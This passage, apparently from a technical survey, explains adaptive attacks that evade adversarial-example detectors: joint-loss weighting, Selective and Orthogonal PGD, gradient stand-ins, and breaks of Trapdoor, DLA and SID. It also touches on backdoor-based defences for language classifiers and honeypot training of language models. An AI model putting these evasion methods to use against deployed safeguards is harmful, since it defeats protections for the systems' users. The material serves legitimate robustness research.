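The formula counts a rejected image as correct if the classifier would have mislabelled it. This is defensible, since a user may prefer no answer to a wrong one, but it also means that adding a detector can appear to raise accuracy. Let a be the classifier's accuracy without the detector, c the share of clean images that are correctly labelled but rejected, and w the share that are mislabelled and rejected. The formula gives a − c + w, while the strict measure gives a − c.

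The two measures give similar results for ContraNet paired with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier's accuracy is 95.50% alone, and Yang and colleagues' formula gives 92.02% with the detector. If the detector rejected exactly 5% of clean images, that 5% was made up of 4.24% that the classifier got right (c) and 0.76% that it got wrong (w), and the strict measure would be 91.3%.

The difference is much greater for the adversarially trained classifier in the AutoAttack test. Its clean accuracy is 85.28% alone, and the formula gives 91.73% with ContraNet. The rise of 6.45 points equals w − c, so the detector must have rejected at least 6.45% of clean images, more than the 5% that Yang and colleagues normally allow. This may be because the 5% covers only correctly labelled images. In that case c would be 4.3% and w 10.7%, and the system would reject 15% of clean images and return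 a correct label for 81%.

He et al. report a similar rise with BEYOND, from 88.74% to 90.81% for one adversarially trained classifier. Because a detector cannot correct a label, such a rise is possible only if some rejections count as correct answers or the rejected images drop out of the denominator.

Lapid and colleagues report that RADAR leaves clean accuracy unchanged because it does not modify the classifier. The classifier's accuracy is unchanged, but the whole system's may be lower because the detector rejects some clean images. One of their CIFAR-10 classifiers labels 92.40% of clean images correctly. At an FPR of 5%, the share both labelled correctly and accepted could be as low as 87.4%, and it would stay at 92.4% only if the classifier had mislabelled every rejected image.

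### What to report

Robust accuracy figures are comparable only if each is reported with the norm and ε, the FPR and the clean images used to compute it, the rule for choosing target labels, the attacks counted in the denominator, and the share of clean images that the system both labels correctly and accepts.

Bryniarski and colleagues' result for SID comes close to this. They used Orthogonal PGD with random wrong labels as targets, an L∞ budget of 0.01 and an FPR of 5%, and 93.1% of all attacks succeeded. A targeted success is also an untargeted one, so on Tramèr's scale SID's robust accuracy with detection was at most 6.9%. They report the classifier's clean accuracy, 94%, but not the share of clean inputs that were both classified correctly and accepted, which must lie between 89% and 94%.

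## Building an attack on the classifier and the detector together

PGD enforces the perturbation budget by clipping each value back into its permitted range. But the attacker has to follow gradients to satisfy the detector's condition, g(x′) ≤ φ, because the images that pass form an irregular region and no simple formula gives the nearest passing image.

### The joint loss and its weight

Traditionally, attackers combine both aims in one loss and minimise it within the budget:

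L(f, x′, t) + λ g(x′).

Here L is the classifier's loss for the target label t, which falls as the classifier's output moves towards t, and λ sets the weight of the detector's score. (An untargeted attacker replaces the first term with −L(f, x′, y).) Researchers still used this joint loss in 2026. *GeoDetect* (2026), on a detector for models that handle images and text together, gives the detector's score an adjustable weight. *USAD* (2026), on a statistical test for adversarial examples, subtracts the test statistic from the classifier's loss and maximises the difference, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1.

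A fixed weight of 1 is arbitrary. If a designer multiplied every detector score and the threshold by ten, the detector would accept and reject the same images. But the attack would weigh the detector ten times as heavily, which could change its success rate.

Tuning λ helps only in part. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that the range of suitable values is unknown beforehand, and that a value suited to the end of an attack may not suit its beginning. Suppose L is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label. The slope of this loss with respect to the target's raw score has magnitude 1 − p, so it falls from 0.99 when p is 1% to 0.01 when p is 99%. If the detector's gradient stays the same size throughout, a λ that balances the two gradients at the start will make the detector's weighted gradient 99 times as large as the classifier's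 near the end. A λ small enough for the end gives the detector almost no weight at first, so the attack may move toward a region where every image gets a high detector score.

*A Few Large Shifts* shows how much λ can matter. Its detector, RLT, checks for inconsistencies between the classifier's layers. The paper attacks RLT on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At an FPR of 50%, robust accuracy fell from 74.8% to 73.0% to 68.5% as λ rose. At an FPR of 5%, it fell only from 23.4% to 20.7%, which is less than the variation between runs (the standard deviation over five runs at λ = 1 was 8 points). The strongest attack used the largest λ tested, so a larger value might have lowered robust accuracy further.

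### Perturbation waste

Bryniarski and colleagues call the main fault of the joint loss perturbation waste. Write the attacker's two conditions as c₁(x′) ≤ 0 and c₂(x′) ≤ 0. An image wastes its budget if, for some margin m > 0,

c₁(x′) < −m while c₂(x′) > 0,

or the same with the conditions exchanged. Suppose a detector rejects scores above 0.5, and an attack ends with an image that scores 0.02 but still has its correct label. The attack has failed, although a score of 0.49 would have been low enough. The attacker could have spent the rest of the change on the label.

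An attacker can also waste effort on a badly chosen goal. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence with one detector per class, where a high score means that the image looks genuine. Only the detector for the predicted class can reject an image. The defence's designers had attacked it with a loss that first changed the classifier's label, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. The detector with the highest score might not belong to the predicted class, and raising its score then achieved nothing.

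Tramèr and colleagues chose a target label t in advance. They perturbed the input until the classifier favoured t by a small margin, then raised only the score of t's detector. They repeated this for all nine wrong labels, with 100 steps each, and kept the best result. At ε = 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, robust accuracy dropped from 30% to 11%.

### Selective PGD

Selective PGD applies a similar idea to any detector and does away with λ. At each step the attacker works on either the classifier or the detector:

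d = ∇L(f, x′, t) if f(x′) ≠ t,

d = ∇g(x′) if f(x′) = t,

x′ ← Π(x′ − αd).

As before, α is the step size and Π clips the image back into the budget. The attacker takes steps against the classifier until the image has the target label, then takes steps to lower the detector's score. If a step against the detector makes the image lose its target label, the next step targets the classifier again. The attack never adds the two gradients, so a large one cannot outweigh a small one.

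The rule doesn't check whether the image already passes the detector. Once both conditions hold, the attacker may stop or keep lowering the score so that the image also passes at stricter thresholds.

Two other attacks look similar but behave differently. Lapid and colleagues also use the name Selective PGD, but their loss includes the classifier's term whenever the label is still correct and the detector's term whenever the detector still flags the image. When both are true, as is often the case early in an attack, this is the joint loss with equal weights. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes an attack that targets the classifier in odd-numbered steps and the detector in even-numbered ones. This fixed schedule can use half the steps on a condition that the image already meets.

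### Orthogonal PGD

Selective PGD can stall when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because each step against the detector undoes part of the last step against the classifier. Orthogonal PGD removes the part of each step that would disturb the other condition. In the steps below, a is the classifier's gradient ∇L(f, x′, t) and b is the detector's gradient ∇g(x′).

1. Choose a target label t and start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
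2. Compute a and b at the current image.
3. If the label is not yet t, set d = a − (a·b / b·b) b. This direction is at right angles to b.
4. If the label is t, set d = b − (a·b / a·a) a. This direction is at right angles to a.
5. Replace x′ with Π(x′ − αd) and return to step 2.

Selective PGD is the same procedure with d = a in step 3 and d = b in step 4.

For example, an image might have only two values, with gradients a = (4, 0) for the classifier's loss and b = (−1, 1) for the detector's score. The attacker wants to lower both, so it steps against the gradient. A step that uses only the classifier's gradient changes the image by −α(4, 0), where α is the step size. To first order, this lowers the classifier's loss by 16α but raises the detector's score by 4α, so the image becomes easier to detect.

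For the orthogonal step, a·b = −4 and b·b = 2, so

d = (4, 0) − (−4/2)(−1, 1) = (4, 0) − (2, −2) = (2, 2).

The change is now −α(2, 2), which lowers the classifier's loss by 8α and changes the detector's score by −α(−2 + 2) = 0. For a step of the same length, the classifier's loss falls 71% as fast as with the plain step. In the detector's step, the orthogonal direction is (0, 1), and stepping against it lowers the detector's score without changing the classifier's loss.

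With plain steps, the attacker could reach the same point, −α(2, 2), by moving −α(4, 0) against the classifier and then −2α(−1, 1) against the detector, but the path is about 2.4 times as long. In this flat example, the orthogonal method shortens the path but doesn't reach a new point. A detour can matter more on the curved surfaces of real networks, because the gradients change along the path.

The gradients do conflict in practice. The RLT paper compares them on 1,000 images from successful PGD attacks. One gradient pushed the image towards a wrong label, and the other lowered RT, one of RLT's two component scores. The cosine of the angle between them was negative for 99.8% of the images, with a median of −0.76 (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means at right angles). At that median, an orthogonal step would lower the classifier's loss about 65% as fast as a plain step of the same length.

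The orthogonal step keeps the detector's score constant only to first order, so a large step can still raise it. Taking the sign of each value, as ordinary PGD does, can also produce a step that is no longer orthogonal to b. If b were (−1, 2), the orthogonal direction would be (3.2, 1.6), whose signs are (1, 1), and a step against (1, 1) would lower the detector's score. In other cases, taking the signs raises the score. Clipping to the budget has a similar effect.

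### Which projection the formula means

In the 2021 preprint, Bryniarski and colleagues print the direction for step 3 as

∇L − proj_∇L ∇g.

Textbooks usually write proj_u v for the projection of v onto u. Under this convention, the formula subtracts a multiple of ∇L from ∇L, so the result lies along ∇L. In the example it would be (4, 0) − (−1, 0) = (5, 0), which raises the detector's score just as a plain step does. The formula gives (2, 2) only if the subscript is the vector being projected and ∇g is the vector it is projected onto.

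The text of the preprint resolves the ambiguity by describing the result as orthogonal to ∇g. In their abstract for ICLR 2022, a machine-learning conference, Bryniarski and colleagues also refer to orthogonalizing the gradients. *PAD* (2023), which discusses the attack in connection with malware detectors, describes the step against the classifier as orthogonal to the detector's gradient. Lapid and colleagues repeat the ambiguous formula. Anyone implementing the attack should check, before taking signs or clipping, that d·b in step 3 and d·a in step 4 are both close to zero.

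### Choosing the target, the steps and the restarts

Many detectors combine several scores, and the attacker must choose which to lower. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defence if gradients can flow through all of it. If one or two parts decide the outcome, they recommend targeting those, because a simpler loss is easier to minimise. A detector with several tests, such as ContraNet, may have one much weaker than the rest, but an attack counts as a success only if the image passes the complete detector.

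Some scores also depend on more than the input: GeoDetect, for example, compares each image with a batch of clean ones. In one of its adaptive tests, the attacker knows the model, the type of detector, its calibration rule and the score, but computes the score with a different clean batch from the detector's. The result therefore applies to attackers who cannot obtain the detector's own batch.

The step size should be well below ε, with enough steps to cross the budget several times. The 2023 attack with the fixed schedule used 20 steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255, so each step was a quarter of the budget. Against another defence with the same ε, Tramèr and colleagues used 50 steps of 1/255. Lapid and colleagues used 100 steps of 0.03 at ε = 16/255 (about 0.063), so each step was nearly half the budget. Steps that large may jump over a narrow region where the input fools both the classifier and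 the detector, and Orthogonal PGD's guarantee is weakest for large steps.

Restarting the attack from other random points guards against an unlucky start. Tramèr and colleagues say that repetitions can often lower measured accuracy by ten percentage points or more. But against the defence with one detector per class, doubling the steps to 200 and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. This suggests their attack was already close to the best it could do.

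Restarts alone are not enough to attack a randomised defence, because each gradient reflects only one random draw. ME-Net, a defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. A 200-step attack left its accuracy at 35%. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step, accuracy fell to 15%.

### Stand-ins for parts without gradients

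Gradient attacks fail on a component such as rounding, whose output stays constant under most small changes and then jumps. A common remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Tramèr and colleagues credit to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The attacker uses the real component to compute the output, but replaces it with a smooth function with similar outputs to compute the gradient. RLT, for instance, converts its scores into ranks among the scores of clean images. These ranks change in jumps, so RLT's designers used BPDA to pass gradients through that stage.

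SPAM is harder to attack. It comes from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. Liu and colleagues turned it into a detector on the theory that an attack disturbs the relations between neighbouring pixels. The detector works in three stages.

1. For each pixel, take the difference from its neighbour, in each of eight directions.
2. Round the differences to whole numbers between −3 and 3.
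3. For each direction, count how often a difference of y is followed by a difference of x, and turn the counts into probabilities.

A classifier then decides from the averaged probabilities whether someone has altered the image. During an attack the pixel values vary continuously, but a very small change usually leaves every rounded difference the same. The counts then don't change either, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

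Bryniarski and colleagues replaced each count with a weighted one. When a pair of neighbouring differences falls into the cell for x and y, it adds A/x to that cell instead of 1, where A is the second difference before rounding. This ratio is often near 1 and changes smoothly with the pixels, so it has a usable gradient. The printed formula is undefined for x = 0, so a new implementation has to treat that case separately. They trained a detector on these smooth features and used its gradients to attack the version with actual counts.

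The best attack that SPAM's designers had tried succeeded less than 3% of the time. With the stand-in, Orthogonal PGD had the following success rates on ImageNet:

| Budget | SR@5 | SR@50 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 98.8% | 54% |
| ε = 0.031 | 100% | 62% |

At an FPR of 50%, robust accuracy was therefore 46% at the smaller budget and 38% at the larger one, both below the 50% that random rejection would give. SPAM still held up better at this setting than at 5%, which Bryniarski and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of pushing an altered image's score below the original's. If every altered image only matched its original's score, half would pass a threshold set at the median clean score, close to the 54% attack success rate at the smaller budget.

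Bryniarski and colleagues tested a modified version of Liu and colleagues' detector. They replaced its ensemble of linear classifiers, through which gradients do not flow easily, with a three-layer neural network. They also left out a richer set of features from the original paper, expecting this to make little difference. The result is strong evidence against using SPAM features for detection, but somewhat weaker evidence against the published ensemble.

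A stand-in can be inaccurate. The ME-Net paper treated the defence's pixel deletion and reconstruction as if together they returned the original image. Tramèr and colleagues found that, for one version of ME-Net, the output looked more like the image with its pixels still missing. They tried a stand-in for the reconstruction alone and passed gradients through the deletion directly, but this attack did slightly worse. A more accurate stand-in does not always give a stronger attack, so it makes sense to try several and test each against the real defence.

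### Keeping the best result for each image

Neither Selective PGD nor Orthogonal PGD is always the more successful attack. Bryniarski and colleagues had more success with Selective PGD against DLA, and with Orthogonal PGD against Trapdoor and SID. Lapid and colleagues ran both attacks, using their own version of Selective PGD, on six detectors and three datasets before any retraining. At an FPR of 5%, the two attacks' success rates never differed by more than three percentage points, but most were above 90%, which left little room for a difference.

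One probable reason is that the two gradients sometimes point in similar directions. If a = (4, 0) again but b = (1, 1), a plain step on the classifier also lowers the detector's score, by 4α. Orthogonal PGD steps against (2, −2) instead, which leaves the detector's score unchanged and lowers the classifier's loss only half as much. The projection removes a part of the step that would have lowered both. An attacker could avoid this by projecting only when a·b is negative.

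The older joint loss can also be the stronger attack. At ε = 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, RLT's robust accuracy was 33.7% under Orthogonal PGD but 20.7% under the joint loss with λ = 1. At an FPR of 50%, the figures were 80.8% and 68.5%. The two attacks may have differed in more than their update rule, so this doesn't prove that the joint loss is better in general. But running only Orthogonal PGD would have overstated RLT's robustness by 12 or 13 points.

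*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and keeping the most damaging result for each image. Let s(a, x) be 1 if the defence stops attack a on image x, and 0 if it does not. For n images,

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σₓ minₐ s(a, x).

This is stricter than choosing the attack with the best average. If two attacks each succeed on 60 of 100 images, reporting either one alone gives a robust accuracy of 40%. The combined robust accuracy is also 40% if they succeed on the same 60 images, but it is 0% if every image falls to at least one of them. The same applies to different values of λ, target labels and restarts.

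If the researcher saves the mislabelled version of each image with the lowest detector score (in a targeted attack, the lowest-scoring version with the target label), they can count successes at any threshold without running a new attack for each FPR. If the defence uses random numbers, the saved image needs to be tested again, because it may have passed by luck. Tramèr and colleagues found that one such classifier mislabelled an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so anyone could fool it by submitting the same image repeatedly.

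Leaving out one attack can distort a comparison. *A Few Large Shifts* reports older detectors' results under Orthogonal PGD only. It therefore lists DLA at a robust accuracy of 62.6% at ε = 0.01 and an FPR of 5%, although Selective PGD had already reduced that accuracy to 17%.

### A new attack for each defence

Bryniarski and colleagues discourage "blindly applying this attack without properly understanding its design criteria". Their method avoids perturbation waste for the detectors they examined, but they note that it isn't the only way to do so and may be wrong for a future defence.

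A year earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, even though the designers had tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

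One of the thirteen is a detector Roth and colleagues published in 2019. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the classifier's raw class scores shift too much. They reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at ε = 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues worked out that an image gets a high detection score if noise easily changes its label or if the classifier is unusually confident about it. Ordinary PGD produces images the classifier is overconfident about, while attacks that look for the smallest possible change produce images whose labels noise easily changes back.

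They therefore dropped the detector from the loss altogether. For each image they picked a clean image from another class, xₜ, and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²,

where z is the list of raw class scores. The altered image then has about the same confidence as an ordinary clean one. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the altered images, or 10% in a more elaborate version with ten kinds of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the loss over random noise, it caught none. The attack has no λ and needs no projection, because matching a genuine image takes care of both conditions.

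Such matching may not work against an adversarially trained classifier, whose scores are much harder to move towards those of another image. Tramèr and colleagues expect it to fail there, but do not settle whether another attack would succeed.

Designing each attack by hand makes detectors hard to compare, since one may score worse only because its attacker had more skill or spent more time. Using the same attack on every detector doesn't solve the problem, because it favours whichever detector the attack suits least. Bryniarski and colleagues suggest adding their method to automated attack tools, which would give every detector the same minimum test. A hand-designed attack can follow.

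The loss, the stand-ins and the step size may differ from one detector to the next, but the budget, the false-positive rate, the images and the attacker's goal can stay fixed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attack each detector in their comparison through its own anomaly score, with every threshold set to a false-positive rate of 5%. When they compare two versions of their own detector, they also use the same source images and target labels for both.

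## Trapdoor, DLA and SID: how they detect attacks and how they were bypassed

Trapdoor and DLA appeared at computer security conferences in 2020, and SID appeared at an AI conference in early 2021. Later in 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues got code and trained models from the designers of all three and attacked them on CIFAR-10 with two methods. Selective PGD targets either the classifier or the detector at each step, and Orthogonal PGD also removes the part of each step that would affect the other one. The tables below give robust accuracy against attacks aimed at random wrong labels, calculated as one minus the published success rates.

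### Trapdoor: weaknesses planted on purpose

Trapdoor, a detector by Shan and colleagues, is based on backdoor attacks. In these attacks, someone slips altered images into a classifier's training data so that the classifier later gives a chosen label to any image with a certain pattern. In Trapdoor, the classifier's owner does this instead. The owner takes four steps for each label t that needs protection.

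1. Choose five squares of 3 by 3 pixels at random positions and fill them with random values.
2. Blend this pattern into randomly chosen training images and give those images the label t.
3. Train the classifier on the ordinary and the altered images together.
4. Run many images with the pattern through the trained classifier and average the activations just before its final softmax step, which turns scores into probabilities. The average is the signature Sₜ.

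The blend in step 2 is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ,

where δ holds the random values and m is 0.1 inside the squares and 0 elsewhere. After training, the classifier gave the label t to at least 97% of the images with t's pattern.

Write h(x) for an input's activations at the same point in the network. When the classifier labels an input t, the detector measures how closely h(x) and the signature point in the same direction,

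cos(h(x), Sₜ) = h(x)·Sₜ / (‖h(x)‖ ‖Sₜ‖),

and rejects the input if the cosine exceeds a threshold φₜ. The owner sets φₜ from the cosines of clean images. Suppose, for illustration, that the network had only three such activations, with a signature of (0, 3, 4) and a threshold of 0.5. An input with activations (1, 3, 4) has a cosine of 0.98, so the detector rejects it. One with activations (3, 4, 0) has a cosine of 0.48 and passes.

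A gradient attack moves an image towards whatever lowers the loss for the target label. The planted pattern creates a broad new region of low loss for t, so Shan and colleagues expected most attacks to end up there and produce images that resemble the signature. They prove that if an altered image's activations are close enough to those of images with the pattern, the classifier will very probably label it t. As they acknowledge, the proof does not show that every successful attack produces such activations, so this has to be tested by experiment.

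Shan and colleagues first tested Trapdoor on a CIFAR-10 classifier with all ten labels protected, using six attacks that ignored the detector. At an FPR of 5%, Trapdoor caught between 94.0% and 100% of each attack's images, including every image made with PGD. The classifier's accuracy on clean images fell only from 87.3% to 86.9%. Shan and colleagues also adjusted Carlini and Wagner's attack to make the classifier more confident in the wrong label. Trapdoor still caught at least 97% of these images, while the detection rate of LID, a rival detector, fell from 90% on CIFAR-10 to below 2%. Trapdoor's result fits the theory that an attack goes deeper into the trap as it lowers the loss further.

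Shan and colleagues also considered attackers who try to remove the trapdoors. In the most extreme case, the attacker has the original classifier, from before the trapdoors were added. Adversarial examples made on that classifier reached their target on the protected CIFAR-10 classifier at most 2.8% of the time. When the attacker instead retrained the protected classifier to remove its trapdoors, the success rate was at most 6.7%. These rates are low because attacks transfer poorly from one network to the other. They are weak evidence of how the defense would fare against an attacker who works on the protected classifier directly and avoids the trapdoor signature.

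### Carlini's partial break and the amended Trapdoor

Nicholas Carlini offered to test the Trapdoor defence after a conference had accepted the paper but before its final version was due. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reports reducing the basic defence's true-positive rate to 0% and its AUC to 0.02, within the original distortion limits. The detector almost always scored the attacked images as less suspicious than ordinary ones. Reversing its decisions would not help for long, since an attacker could then aim for high scores. Carlini also released a screen recording of the whole attack, which took two and a half hours.

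Shan and colleagues added two of Carlini's attacks to the final paper. In the oracle signature attack, the attacker knows the planted patterns, computes the signature from them, and searches for an image that the model assigns the target label but whose activations are as far from the signature as possible.

The trapdoor vault attack doesn't require the signature.

1. Run an ordinary attack towards the label t on many images. Most of them fall into the trapdoor.
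2. Estimate the signature from the activations of these failed attempts.
3. Run a new attack that seeks the label t while staying away from the estimate.

The vault attack works because the trap is so reliable. The more consistently ordinary attacks fall into it, the better they reveal the signature. Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker has the classifier but not the detector. The vault attack undermines this assumption by reconstructing the secret part of the detector from the classifier alone.

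Both attacks ran for up to 10,000 optimisation steps. This is far more than usual, but Shan and colleagues accept it as reasonable for a real attacker. They then made two changes to the defence. The detector may compare only a random sample of neurons from several layers, and the owner can change the sample at any time. The owner may also plant several trapdoors for each label.

In tests of the amendments on MNIST, the oracle signature attack succeeded almost 90% of the time against a detector that compares all the neurons, and about 40% when the detector sampled 5% of them. Adding more trapdoors made little difference. Against the vault attack, combining several trapdoors with sampling 5% of the neurons brought the success rate below 40%.

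An attack that works 40% of the time is still a serious threat. The estimate is rough because each figure comes from 50 attacks, ten on each of five classifiers. If those attacks were independent, the margin of error at 40% would be about 14 percentage points either way. Shan and colleagues write that both attacks "effectively break" the basic version and call their results on the amendments preliminary.

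### Trapdoor under Orthogonal PGD, and an attack that imitates clean images

A year later, Bryniarski and colleagues tested Trapdoor using its published code. The version they describe includes neuron randomisation, which leaves the same random set of neurons out of both the signature and the comparison. They first ran a one-step attack that ignores the detector. It cut the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector separated attacked from clean images almost perfectly (AUC 0.994). The two adaptive attacks gave very different results.

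| Trapdoor: robust accuracy | ε = 0.01, FPR 5% | ε = 0.01, FPR 50% | ε = 8/255, FPR 5% | ε = 8/255, FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal PGD | 0% | 7.0% | 0% | 8.0% |
| Selective PGD | 0.2% | 49.5% | 0.4% | 37.2% |

At an FPR of 5%, Trapdoor stopped practically nothing, even at the smaller budget. At an FPR of 50%, where rejecting images at random would give 50%, it stopped 7% or 8% of the Orthogonal PGD attacks. (The paper's text gives a success rate above 99.9% even at an FPR of 50%, but its table has 93% and 92%, and the robust accuracies here follow the table.)

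The rise from 7.0% to 8.0% at the larger budget can't be a real gain in robustness. Any image within 0.01 of the original is also within 8/255 of it, so an ideal attacker would do at least as well with the larger budget. The extra point reflects an imperfect search or chance variation, so these figures are only approximate.

Bryniarski and colleagues had to convert the defence from one software library to another, and a mistake in the conversion could have made their attack appear to work when it did not. They therefore sent their adversarial images to Shan and colleagues, who confirmed that the images evaded the detector.

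Trapdoor failed because planting new weaknesses in a classifier doesn't remove its ordinary adversarial examples. Attacks missed these only because the planted weaknesses were easier to find. Once an attack lowers the detector's cosine similarity as well as the classifier's loss, the planted weaknesses are no longer the easiest to find. The cosine similarity is also a smooth function of the image, so the attacker can use its gradient directly, without a substitute function.

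*Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) presents what it describes as a black-box attack. Carlini's attacks move activations away from the trapdoor signature, whereas this one makes adversarial examples whose activations cannot be told apart from those of clean images in the target category. This difference matters for the amendments to Trapdoor, because an image that avoids one estimated signature may still look suspicious on a different sample of neurons or resemble a second trapdoor. An image that matches clean images on all its activations should pass whichever neurons the detector samples and however many signatures it holds, unless the detector also rejects the clean images.

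The same idea later worked on text. DARCY is a trapdoor defence for language classifiers that looks for universal triggers, short strings of words that cause errors when added to many different texts. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) describes triggers that give the altered texts activations like those of harmless texts in a randomly chosen category. These triggers reduced DARCY's true-positive rate by at least 40.8%.

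*Training with Honeypots* (2026) also plants a weakness, but its aim is to give a successful attacker a decoy instead of real help. It trains language models on decoy answers to harmful requests. Decoys that are too nonsensical may be too far from a genuine harmful answer to attract an adaptive attack, but making them too realistic may give the attacker some help. Trapdoor had a similar problem attracting attacks, because its planted patterns drew in only attackers who had no reason to avoid them.

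### DLA: a second network that reads the first one's activations

DLA does not change the classifier. Its idea comes from software testing, where researchers had begun to measure which neurons a test input activates. Sperl and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples activate the dense layers in a distinctive way. In these layers, every neuron connects to every neuron in the previous layer.

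1. Attack the classifier with a known method and keep the images that fool it.
2. Run these images and clean images through the classifier, and record the activations of all its dense layers as one long list of numbers.
3. Train a second network, the alarm model, to tell the two kinds of list apart.

The alarm model is an ordinary network with five hidden layers and two outputs, one for clean inputs and one for adversarial inputs. Sperl and colleagues recommend training a separate alarm model for each known attack and running them in parallel. The operator decides whether one alarm is enough to reject an input or several must agree.

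DLA did much better on the handwritten digits of MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the alarm models wrongly flagged 2% of clean images on average and missed 1% of attacks. On CIFAR-10, across five attacks and two classifiers, they wrongly flagged 16% to 37% of clean images and missed 11% to 28% of attacks. The attacks were not designed to evade the detector, and each alarm model was tested on the attack method it was trained on.

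Sperl and colleagues summarize the results with F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The scores on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.73 to 0.86. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that rejects every input would score 0.67 on this test set, where half the images were attacks.

The alarm models also performed poorly on some unfamiliar attacks. One trained on DeepFool was only 57% accurate at separating clean images from those made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is close to chance. Sperl and colleagues still expected DLA to detect most future attacks, because it did well on several other unfamiliar ones.

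The DLA paper also reports an adaptive attack that treats the classifier and alarm model as one network and searches for the smallest change that fools both. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 84.1% of the time. The paper bases its claim of robustness mainly on perturbation size. Fooling the classifier alone took an average L2 change of 0.14, while fooling both took 5.06, about 36 times as much.

A distance like this depends on how hard the attacker searches for a smaller one. Sperl and colleagues allowed up to 3,000 optimisation steps and 20 rounds of tuning the balance between distance and success on MNIST, but only 100 steps and five rounds on CIFAR-10. Those settings were enough to attack the classifier alone, which is easier than evading the detector as well.

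The attacks by Bryniarski and colleagues suggest that much smaller changes would have worked. Both attacks succeeded every time at an FPR of 5% with ε = 8/255, which limits the L2 length of a change to 1.74, about a third of 5.06.

| DLA: robust accuracy | ε = 0.01, FPR 5% | ε = 0.01, FPR 50% | ε = 8/255, FPR 5% | ε = 8/255, FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal PGD | 62.6% | 83.7% | 0% | 28.2% |
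| Selective PGD | 17.0% | 55.9% | 0% | 13.5% |

Selective PGD succeeded on 86.5% of attempts at the larger budget even when the detector rejected half of all clean images, so a stricter threshold in the original experiment would not explain a distance of 5.06. Bryniarski and colleagues used the designers' trained models, and Sperl and colleagues also confirmed that this attack bypassed the detector.

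DLA's alarm model is itself a trained classifier, and it is vulnerable to adversarial examples just like the classifier it guards. It learned what activations look like under a handful of known attacks, none of which was designed to disguise them. Its gradient with respect to the image passes through the guarded classifier's layers, so an attacker can compute it as easily as the gradient of that classifier's output.

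In one of their own experiments on DLA, Sperl and colleagues trained an alarm model on clean images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, and it could not learn to recognise them. They took this as evidence that the distinctive activations come from attacks and not from errors in general, which is probably right. But it also means that the classifier can mislabel an image without leaving any trace in its dense layers that an alarm model can find. An attacker can therefore evade detection by making an adversarial example that resembles one of these ordinary mistakes.

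### What the gap between the two attacks on DLA means

At ε = 0.01 and an FPR of 5%, changing only the attack's update rule changes DLA's robust accuracy by 45.6 points. At the same setting, DLA leads SID by 55.7 points under Orthogonal PGD, but by only 10.1 points when each detector faces whichever attack lowers its robust accuracy more. Testing with Orthogonal PGD alone can therefore make DLA look like a different class of defence, although the 10.1-point lead suggests a modest difference between two weak defences.

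Selective PGD is also unreliable as the only test. Against Trapdoor at ε = 0.01 and an FPR of 50%, it left a robust accuracy of 49.5%, about the same as random rejection, while Orthogonal PGD left 7.0%. Bryniarski and colleagues do not explain why Selective PGD is the stronger attack on DLA. Measuring the angle between DLA's two gradients during the attack would show whether they often point in similar directions. If they do, Orthogonal PGD's projection hurts the attack more than it helps.

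Counting the more damaging of the two attacks for each image could lower DLA's robust accuracy further. Selective PGD succeeded on 83.0% of attempts and Orthogonal PGD on 37.4%, so the combined robust accuracy is between 0% and 17.0%. At an FPR of 50%, the attacks succeeded on 44.1% and 16.3% of attempts, respectively, so the combined robust accuracy is between 39.6% and 55.9%, which may be below the 50% that random rejection would achieve.

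At 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, the gap disappears because the constraints are loose enough for even a weak attack to succeed every time. Stronger attacks do better when solutions are scarce, at small budgets and high false-positive rates, which is also where detectors get their best scores. A high robust accuracy at ε = 0.01 therefore needs to be confirmed with a wider range of attacks than a low one does.

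Some of DLA's remaining 17.0% may also be due to the classifier rather than the detector. With changes of only 0.01 and a randomly chosen target label, an attack may sometimes miss its target even without a detector. Bryniarski and colleagues do not report how often that happened, so the result doesn't show how many attacks the alarm model itself stopped.

### SID: two classifiers that should agree

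SID relies on the shape of a classifier's decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where the predicted label changes. Earlier research had found that these boundaries are flat in most directions around a clean image and sharply curved in a few, and that adversarial changes tend to point towards the curved parts. *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* concludes that bending only the curved parts of the boundary would change the labels of many adversarial examples while leaving those of most clean images unchanged.

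To get such a boundary, Tian and colleagues train a second classifier on a transformed version of each image. A wavelet transform splits the image x into four smaller parts, one with the coarse shapes (x₁) and three with fine detail in different directions (x₂, x₃ and x₄). The second classifier takes their weighted sum

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄,

and learns the four weights along with its other parameters. Apart from the size of its input, it has the same structure as the first classifier, and the two train separately.

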